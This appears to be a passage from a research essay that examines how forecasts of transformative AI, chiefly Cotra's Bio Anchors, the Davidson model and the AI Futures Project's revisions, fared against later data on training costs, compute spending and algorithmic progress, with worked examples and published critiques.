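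Timing accounts for another large part of the gap, since a run uses up only a few months of the equipment's life. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Suppose it all lasts four years, which is pessimistic for the buildings. A run that filled the site for three months would then use up a sixteenth of the upfront cost, or $2.4 billion, and add about $0.2 billion in operating costs, for a total of $2.6 billion.

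This would be five times the cost of Grok 4 and twice what Cotra's path gives for 2026, but less than 1% of her ceiling. To reach the ceiling in three months, a developer would need about 115 such data centres working on one model, and they would cost $4.4 trillion to build. The cloud companies would need more than six years to pay for them at $700 billion a year, even if they bought nothing else and the oldest chips still worked at the end.

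A training run costing a few billion dollars, however, needs no new construction. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Over three months, that is about 3.3 billion chip-hours, thirteen times what Grok 4 took. A company with a site that size could exceed Cotra's figure for 2026 by using it only for one training run for three months. It would lose revenue and forgo experiments, which may be worth more than the larger model to a company short of computing capacity.

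Further growth in capital spending will be harder to fund from profits. Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz projected in June 2026 that the five cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year, so more of the funding will have to come from borrowing or new investors. Even without further growth in capital spending, the leading developers have some room to expand by renting a larger share of the world's existing chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up much of that room within a few years, after which their computation can grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

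## The reasons forecasters gave for changing their dates

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, when the most expensive published training run had cost about $4 million. Most of the spending boom came later, so it cannot have caused the change. She listed seven reasons in rough order of importance, and the one about investment was fourth.

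Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. That triples the odds, which implies she thought what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her forecast now reached 10% by about 2026 and 60% by about 2050, compared with about 2032 and 2064 before.

### A smaller system to train

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research and engineering, since that automation could lead to an AI scientist much sooner. For example, if people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would reduce that to one year.

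This lower bar was her most important reason. One reader objected that the example treats human labour as the main limit on AI research, when researchers at the frontier are often short of compute. If the reader is right, automated researchers would speed up the field much less than one would expect from their numbers, and the compute budget would still matter after they arrived.

The lower bar also affected what the model would have to learn. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the ability to pick up unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. Training that ability might require tasks as long as the time a person takes to learn a skill, which had raised her median for the effective horizon length to several hours. She had since come to believe that the first transformative systems could do without such training, because a model that writes code for AI research can learn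 from short tasks and an enormous supply of existing programs. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that the training itself would take less compute than she had thought.

Her third reason was a new anchor for a brain-scale model trained much like a language model. The old short-horizon anchor had spread the horizon length between one second and 1,000 seconds, with an average of about 32 seconds, while a language model gets feedback about once a second. Because the training requirement is proportional to the horizon length, the new anchor needs about 32 times fewer FLOP. A developer would need 32 times the budget to reach the old anchor equally soon.

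All three reasons lower the training requirement, and none of them depends on what anyone was spending.

### More investment, but a later billion-dollar run

Cotra's fourth reason was a feedback loop that Davidson included in his model, in which AI's success attracts investment and speeds up research. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point. If AI systems had lucrative uses in the near term, she expected investment in hardware and software research to rise faster than its historical trend.

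The argument is mostly about research budgets. More research lets developers buy more FLOP per dollar and achieve more with each FLOP, but it doesn't require any developer to spend more on its largest training run. After technology shares fell in 2022, however, Cotra thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was somewhat less likely. She listed this among her reasons for expecting transformative AI later, but considered those reasons, taken together, much weaker than her reasons for expecting it sooner.

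The two remarks are compatible, because a downturn can limit budgets for a few years and profitable products can still attract investment later. But Cotra was also surprised at how few profitable products there were. She had expected personal assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than the existing ones did. Her case for faster investment therefore depended on an expectation that had not yet come true in 2022.

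Another reason for a later date was DeepMind's work on Chinchilla. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, and the new results suggested that it grows in direct proportion. A reader found it odd that a more efficient way to train models should lead to a later date. Reaching a given level of performance does take less compute with the new method, but Cotra fixes the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now needs more data and therefore more compute. The reader's complaint seems fair, since developers care about performance and have no reason to copy the brain's size.

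Cotra still expected transformative AI to be expensive. She guessed there was only about a 15% chance of training it for less than $10 billion, so her 2040 median still assumed a very large increase in developers' spending.

### Faster progress on less money

Cotra's fifth reason was that deep learning had kept improving with scale. Her model had assumed an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would produce a transformative model if developers used enough computation and data. She became modestly more confident in that assumption after two more years in which progress did not stall.

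Cotra's sixth reason was that AI systems had improved on several benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted. A reader pointed out that the surprise came mainly from MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), where researchers had combined fairly simple techniques with a great deal of computation. Forecasters who were surprised by the scores may therefore have underestimated spending. That explanation doesn't apply to Cotra, who had overestimated spending in 2020 and 2021. As far as she could tell in 2022, AI had progressed faster than expected with much less spending than she had projected.

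The last reason was a correction to the price of computation. Cotra now thought that her figure for 2020, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, should have been nearly ten times higher:

- **2.5 times** because she had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference when the newer A100 was about to replace it.
- **2.5 times** because large companies pay less than the public rental price.
- **1.5 times** because developers had learned to get about half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, up from a third.

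Multiplied together, these give 9.4, or a little over three doublings. Raising the 2025 budget from $1 billion to $9.4 billion would have increased that year's computation by the same factor. Cotra nevertheless listed this correction last, which suggests that she ordered the list by her sense of what had persuaded her, not by a calculation with the model.

Cotra did not list faster algorithmic progress as a separate reason for changing her dates. One reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later singled out this input as the one she got badly wrong.

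### When the boom cannot continue

Another reader found it strange that Cotra's new probabilities rose by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only one point a year until 2050. Under those probabilities, somebody who reached 2040 without transformative AI would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

Cotra replied that the drop might be reasonable because of spending. Budgets for training runs were small in 2022, so developers could increase them quickly, and each year of rapid growth brought a new chance of producing transformative AI. If they had not succeeded by some point in the 2040s or 2050s, they would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training models and would find it hard to keep raising the amount. Spending would then grow more slowly, and so would the probability of success.

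The reader agreed that growth would slow but disagreed about when. To justify such a sharp bend at 2040, Cotra would need to be quite sure growth would slow that year. If it might slow at any time over several decades, the bend should be gradual. This is a good objection, especially since Cotra's own path passes $10 billion for a single run in the early 2030s.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the same concern. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the standard measurements. In the model, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Algorithmic progress does not make up for the slowdown, because developers need computation for the experiments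 that lead to better algorithms.

The paper checks part of this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, time horizon rises roughly linearly with training computation when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope is the same for both families. This is good evidence that larger training runs produce longer time horizons. It doesn't show how much algorithmic progress would slow if developers had less computation for experiments, which is the more important question.

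### Cotra's statements from 2023 to 2026

Cotra has kept publishing forecasts since 2022, but for different events. In the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could automate 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave four years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave forty. Cotra's 2036 date is four years earlier than her 2040 median for transformative AI, but this doesn't show that she had changed her mind, because AI might be able to do those jobs some time before it transforms the economy.

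At about the start of 2025, she wrote in a comment under *AI Timelines* that her timelines had become substantially shorter. The main reason was that AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. She compared her views with Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for AI that would help AI research as much as a tenfold increase in labour. Her reply implies a median of 2031 or 2032 for that milestone, with a 25% chance by 2028. The milestone is weaker than transformative AI, so her median for transformative AI would have been somewhat later.

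In January 2026 she reviewed her predictions for the previous year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion over 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. A friend estimated the starting figure at $6.4 billion, which would mean revenue grew nearly fivefold, closer to the almost fourfold growth she had forecast. She predicted $110 billion for December 2026.

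This reverses the situation of 2022, when benchmark scores had improved faster than forecast and products had lagged. Revenue on that scale supports her old argument that successful products would draw in more investment, but she did not use it to calculate a new date. Instead she gave probabilities for the end of 2026, including 10% for near-full automation of AI research, which she defined as the leading company being able to dismiss its whole technical staff and have its progress slow by less than a quarter. She gave 5% to AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field.

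Less than two months later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative". She had forecast, for example, that the longest time horizon, at 50% reliability, would grow from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Again, she changed her view because of what AI systems could do. She has since debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, about yet another event, AI that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. They disagree about whether this is nearly imminent or may never happen. In January she had given it a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026.

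Other accounts of the period emphasize similar factors. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) presents seven exhibits, starting with AI revenue and METR's time horizons, and none of them is the cost of training runs.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has since revised its dates in both directions. It forecasts several events:

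- **Superhuman coder:** an AI that matches a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, each working 30 times faster and with 30 copies of each.
- **Automated Coder:** an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- **AGI:** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

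The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. The AGI dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the Automated Coder dates come from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Revised | Forecaster | Event | Old median | New median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | An extrapolation from benchmarks, and smaller gains from the first stage of training |
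| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2032 | 2031 | Results of the *AI 2027* timelines model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to that model, and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 | About 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
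| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 | 2035 | Early results of a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2030 | December 2030 | None |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster progress in programming by AI agents |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in programming by AI agents |

In April 2026, both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Several newspapers had reported a much larger delay after *AI 2027* because they compared the year the group had considered most likely with a median from the later model.

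Greenblatt had also argued from measured capability in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He expected time horizons to keep doubling about every 170 days for two years and saw no particular reason for a qualitative speed-up.

The stated reasons may be incomplete. By January 2024, Lifland had moved his AGI median from 2050 to 2038. He could not remember exactly why, though he thought GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 update had probably contributed. He later moved it to 2035, which he attributed partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Cotra had worried about similar pressures in 2022, because she constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early.

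Only one of the group's revisions comes with a breakdown in years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, with every input at its median value. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI systems speed up research before they become superhuman coders. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to research and also contained a bug. New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons, added about a year. Including the compute needed for experiments added about another year, since the old model had counted only labour.

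The group attributed the remaining year of delay to slower projected growth in the leading developer's computation and workforce. This is the closest the group came to naming spending as a cause. However, the year also includes the effect of slower hiring, and limits on chip production or energy can also slow growth in computation.

Kokotajlo had a related reason for caution at the time. AI systems had been improving faster since 2024, and he suspected this was because developers had rapidly increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning. They could not keep increasing it at the same pace once it took up most of their training computation, so he expected progress to slow. But the next models continued the faster trend. By April 2026 he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to four.

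He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months. Like Cotra in 2022, he revised his estimate of what the milestone required as well as his estimate of how quickly AI was approaching it.

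The AI Futures Project made its dates slightly earlier again in August 2026, when it added two methods for estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold at the time and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or until about May 2028. The other method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. It treats revenue as a measure of AI capability and does not model what the company could buy with the money.

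The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The group also specified that its forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The forecasters had not agreed on whether to assume this in April, so the August medians are not strictly comparable with the April ones.

Brendan Halstead, who worked on the update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, noted that the model's projections of computation and labour had not changed since December 2025. The earlier dates that the forecasters gave in 2026 therefore don't result from higher projected spending, although Halstead now expected more capital spending on AI than he had in December. As of 24 November 2026, the AI Futures Project had not published another revision.

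## How much the spending error moved the forecast dates

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on both willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%, a tripling each year. Alexander thinks that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

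Nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, so calling Davidson's 2043 forecast wrong means comparing it with newer forecasts. When a reader on Astral Codex Ten asked how anyone could already make that claim, the reply was that it is a judgement call, but that the date depends on an assumed rate of algorithmic progress now known to be too low. Modellers can test how far the dates move when they put better inputs into the same model.

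### Expected growth of 3.6-fold or 2.5-fold

Alexander's measured figures come from Epoch AI via John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025. The table compares them with the growth the older models assumed. Cotra's rows are products of the rates described in earlier sections.

| Yearly multiple | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, up to 2025 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
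| Cotra, after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Davidson, original settings | about 2 | about 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Measured, as Alexander gives it | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 |
| Measured, as Crox gives it | 4 to 5 | 3 | about 12 |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. An earlier wording of the sentence, archived under the blog heading *Model*, has "3.6x more effective compute each year", so he meant growth in total effective compute. But Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson, and Cotra's rates after 2025 also come to 2.5. The 3.6 is probably a slip, since it is also the measured growth of physical compute. A reader who summarised Alexander's figures put the old totals at two to three times a year, which fits 2.5 but not 3.6.

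The slip makes the spending forecasts look more accurate than they were. Dividing 10.7 by 3.6 gives almost exactly three, so the whole shortfall seems to come from not foreseeing threefold algorithmic progress. With 2.5 as the expected figure, effective compute grew by 2.1 more doublings a year than Cotra's later rates imply. Algorithms account for 1.2 of those doublings, modestly more than the 0.9 from physical compute.

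### Where the 30% came from

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the oldest. The 2019 model needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

She then lengthened the halving time to between 24 and 42 months, depending on the anchor, equivalent to gains of 22% to 41% a year. She reasoned that researchers can directly optimise a narrow task with a clear benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure the progress. She expected many readers to want a different adjustment.

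Her evidence explains more of the error than her caution does. Threefold annual progress is 1.58 doublings a year, compared with the paper's rate of 0.75 and hers of about 0.4. Using the paper's figure unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap between her rate and 1.58.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. A reader of Astral Codex Ten added that Hernandez and Brown had also reported halving times of between 25 days and six months on other tasks, mostly harder ones that used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Even a six-month halving time cuts the compute needed fourfold each year. The paper's own results therefore suggested that the AlexNet figure might understate the pace of progress,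 although Cotra could not have known which task was the better guide.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether one bad input was to blame. He suggested that social pressure might have largely settled the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. He said he was not alleging deliberate deception. Alexander replied that he had come to believe this less after looking into it, because Cotra had only one suitable study to work from and so had little freedom to choose the number. Ngo pointed to her 2022 update, which shortened the forecast through several changes, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. The update shows that she had other ways to reach an earlier date, but it is poor evidence that she would have used them to keep a late one.

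### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. He used Epoch AI's trends for training compute and algorithms, and he lowered the training requirement with 2022 algorithms from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. The dates below are for AI that could readily perform every task in the economy.

| Inputs changed | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's trends | Late 2034 |
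| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His headline date of about 2030 averages scenarios that run from 2026 (aggressive) to 2035 (conservative). Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 "with Epoch's numbers", but those numbers alone give late 2034, and the lower requirement made the bigger difference.

Crox derived that requirement from an estimate that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken around 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, and Crox placed the 2024 systems near the bottom of that range. He admitted that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. A large part of his revision therefore depends on an informal judgement about chatbots and coding tools.

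The first change also mixes several errors together, because Epoch AI's trends cover spending, hardware prices and algorithms. A rough split is possible in doublings. Effective compute grows by about 2.3 more doublings a year in the updated model than in the original. Algorithms supply about 1.25 of these. Spending supplies only 0.2 to 0.4, since Davidson already had it growing 1.9- to 2.2-fold a year and Crox's figure is 2.5-fold. Cheaper hardware makes up most of the rest. If the five or six years saved divide in the same proportions, faster spending brought the date forward by a year at most. (The model has feedback loops, so the true division could be somewhat different.)

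Crox did not expect spending to keep growing that fast in any case. He calculated that by about 2030 each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next models, and roughly as much again to serve customers. He thought companies would pay this only if AGI seemed very close. His central scenario therefore assumes that the growth of training compute slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold a year by 2030.

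In that scenario, developers train their 2027 models in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. When a reader objected that the data centres would cost more, Crox agreed. He had assumed the largest run would take roughly half of a developer's compute budget, but GPT-4.5's final run took only about 5% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. If that share is typical, the cost of a run can stay near his projection while the developer's total compute spending is many times larger. He accepted that his model therefore could not show that such runs were financially feasible.

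### Too fast before 2025, too slow after it

Whether Cotra's spending path made her forecast too early or too late depends on the period. She assumed that the cost of the largest training run would grow fourfold a year up to 2025, but the measured growth for frontier models was 2.4-fold a year. After 2025, she assumed growth of only about 1.4-fold a year.

By 2025 Cotra's forecast budget was 2.5 times too high, which on its own would make her forecast date about a year too early. But computation was also cheaper than she expected, which cancelled the error, and the largest run used about as many FLOP as she had forecast. A reader argued to Alexander that a forecast from 2020 deserved some allowance for bad luck, because ChatGPT's success set off the boom and could easily not have happened. Alexander replied that Cotra had "miraculously" got investment right, apparently referring to this match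 in FLOP, which meant that her forecast for 2025 needed no such allowance.

Cotra's error about algorithms was also growing. From 2020 to 2025, improvement of 30% a year makes each FLOP 3.7 times as effective, while threefold improvement a year makes it 243 times as effective. The difference is six doublings, which take more than four and a half years at the 1.3 doublings a year that Cotra's model assumes after 2025.

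The later part of her spending path is more likely to make the forecast too late, and any delay the path causes comes entirely from years that have not happened yet. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 2.4-fold a year from its actual 2025 level, it will exceed her path in about 2027, and the gap will keep widening. But this is an extrapolation, and Kaplan's disclosure gives some reason to doubt it.

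### A worked example

The following calculation, which comes from none of the forecasters, illustrates how many years earlier the forecast dates would fall if spending grew faster. It starts in 2025 with a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $1 billion, as Cotra forecast. Spending then grows by 0.5 doublings a year, and hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency by 0.4 each. Spending cannot exceed Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, or $260 billion in 2025.

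The table gives the number of years until the run becomes affordable. "Faster spending" means 2.4-fold growth a year and "faster algorithms" means threefold.

| Requirement with 2025 algorithms (FLOP) | Original rates | Faster spending | Faster algorithms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 8.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10³² | 13.8 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| 10³⁴ | 19.7 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

In the first row, the developer needs 2,500 times the effective compute of 2025, or 11.3 doublings. At the original rate of 1.3 doublings a year, that takes almost nine years. If spending grows 2.4-fold a year, it adds 1.26 doublings a year instead of 0.5, which raises the total rate to 2.06 and shortens the wait to five and a half years. The run then costs about $120 billion, still below the ceiling.

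The developer needs almost twenty years to reach a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP whether spending grows quickly or slowly. The faster path reaches the spending ceiling after six and a half years and the slower one after seventeen and a half, and from then on the two budgets are identical. If the first run costs $400 million, close to the estimate for Grok 4, the ceiling is further off, but faster spending still saves only a little under a year. Threefold algorithmic progress has no such ceiling in this example, and it halves the wait to ten years.

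The number of years attributable to the spending error also depends on the order of the corrections. For 10³⁰ FLOP, correcting for faster spending moves the forecast date more than three years earlier if that correction comes first, but only about one year earlier if it comes after the correction for algorithms.

The rows also show the effect of underestimating algorithmic progress before 2025. Cotra gave the most weight to her medium-horizon anchor, which has a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Her assumed rate of progress lowers that to about 10³⁴ by 2025 (the bottom row), while threefold annual progress lowers it to about 10³² (the middle row). Correcting the rate of progress both before and after 2025 shortens the wait from 19.7 years to 7.2, and faster spending shortens it by another 1.7 years. That would put the median for this anchor in about 2030 or 2031.

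This example leaves out Cotra's caps on algorithmic gains, which reduced the effect of the superforecasters' optimism. If gains after 2025 are capped at 1,000-fold, progress of threefold a year hits that limit in a little over six years, and reaching 10³⁴ FLOP takes 16 years instead of ten. Alexander's claim that correcting one number would nearly have fixed her forecast holds only if she had also raised these caps.

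### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold rate is an estimate for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because the scale uses no information about dates or training compute, it can be used to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability fell, which was about sixfold each year.

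A single number is a crude measure of a model's capability. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. But the scale has a large advantage over single benchmarks because it can show long trends. Models reach the top scores on a single benchmark within months or a few years, after which it can't measure further progress.

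Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a higher best guess still, of tenfold a year once post-training is included. Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he acknowledges that his numbers are rough. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Developers keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few data points, and some fit a trend to only a handful of models. An earlier paper of Ho's also assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

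*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line to the models that reached that capability with the least compute. This gives the rate for capabilities that AI already has, whereas a forecast of transformative AI requires the rate for capabilities that no system has yet, and the two could be very different. For example, a developer can use little compute to train a small model on a large model's output, but only after someone has used much more to train the large one.

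In the worked example, the wait for 10³⁴ FLOP is 13 years at the low end of Ho's interval (twofold) and four years at the high end (fiftyfold). His best guess gives six years. The choice between the two spending paths can change the wait by much less than this nine-year difference.

### Spending may be part of the algorithmic gains

Spending and algorithms may not be separate inputs, although the comparison so far has treated them that way. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger runs, so their measured benefit rises as developers spend more, even if nobody invents anything new.

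The main example is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer in the experiments needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. This switch and another innovation of this kind, the rebalancing of model size and data that followed Chinchilla, together account for 88% of the total estimated gain between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

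If this is right, part of the apparent error about algorithms is an error about compute growth. A developer with a flat budget would have made less algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who corrected the assumption about algorithms but left assumed spending low would be counting gains that only occur in large training runs. A future slowdown in spending would also delay the forecast dates by more years than the worked example implies.

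The evidence is thin, though. The experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the largest gains are supposed to appear, and they leave out better data and post-training. Ho thinks improvements in data explain much of the measured progress. He also points out that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if compute growth causes most of the gains.

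*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates progress by combining the gains from individual innovations. It attributes perhaps a threefold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network on each piece of text. Five smaller changes covered by the experiments give less than 1.5-fold combined, and the paper guesses at another twofold from tricks the experiments missed. Multiplied together, these gains come to about ninefold, which progress of threefold a year would reach in two years. Either the rest of the measured gains come from elsewhere, such as data and larger runs, or the measured rates are too high.

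### Fixed inputs and hidden dependence

Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's use of fixed rates for hardware prices and algorithms. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. Alexander suggests that using distributions instead of fixed rates would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more work.

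A distribution over halving times would have helped only if it had been wide enough. In the worked example, the halving times that Cotra considered, from 24 to 42 months, give waits of about 17½ to 23 years for 10³⁴ FLOP, well above the ten years that threefold progress gives. A forecaster would have had to include the much shorter halving times that Hernandez and Brown found on harder tasks. The forecast would then have given early dates a higher probability, even if its median had hardly moved.

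The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's Law will continue, meaning here that computation will keep getting cheaper at a steady rate. If it does, somebody will eventually be able to afford almost any training run. Nostalgebraist also cautioned readers in passing about the forecast for algorithms, on which Cotra had done little research.

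Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date from them. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's Law breaks down, so the assumption will not have mattered much. But he calls Nostalgebraist "spiritually correct", because the result did depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. One reader found this too generous to a critic who had picked the wrong input as the main problem.

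Nostalgebraist's point is stronger for distant dates than Alexander allows. Once spending reaches its ceiling, nearly all further growth has to come from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. If hardware prices stopped falling in 2025 and Cotra's other rates held, the wait for 10³⁴ FLOP would grow from 20 years to 37, while the wait for 10³⁰ would grow only from about nine years to twelve and a half. A long forecast, such as Cotra's original median of thirty years, therefore depends on Moore's Law far more than a short one.

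### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach. He did not believe that the computation done by the brain or by evolution puts any useful limit on how much compute an AI system needs. He also expected researchers to find ways of using compute too different from those of 2020 to be modeled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. On this view, even a perfect spending forecast would not have made the predicted date reliable.

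Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She did not claim that transformative AI would come from the deep learning methods of 2020, and she discussed what would follow if researchers took another route. This is a fair defence of what she wrote, but it does less to defend her median. If researchers found a new route early, the calculated date would be too late, and her model provided no way to estimate how likely that was.

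Alexander initially judged that the predicted break had not occurred. By early 2026, AI progress still followed fairly smooth trends, apart from a change around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He doubted that this change was large enough to explain Cotra's error. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replied that reasoning models were exactly the sort of thing he had meant. He had kept quiet about the idea at the time to avoid drawing attention to it. In his original critique, he did write that even an improvement within deep learning, such as better mixture-of-experts methods, could upset the calculation if it saved enough compute. Alexander said he had thought Yudkowsky was predicting something bigger, and he edited the passage slightly.

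OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite weaker pretraining, which supports Yudkowsky's view of how AI progress happens. A forecaster who tracked only the cost of the biggest training run would have missed this gain.

Reasoning models are less of a problem for the idea of effective compute, because forecasters can count them as an algorithmic gain, as Ho tries to do in his tenfold estimate. But he can include them only because they now exist, whereas in 2020 Cotra would have had to guess the size of the gain with no trend to go on. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than she did, since either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would look for something better. His reasoning did not give a rate of progress that she could have used instead of her 30%.
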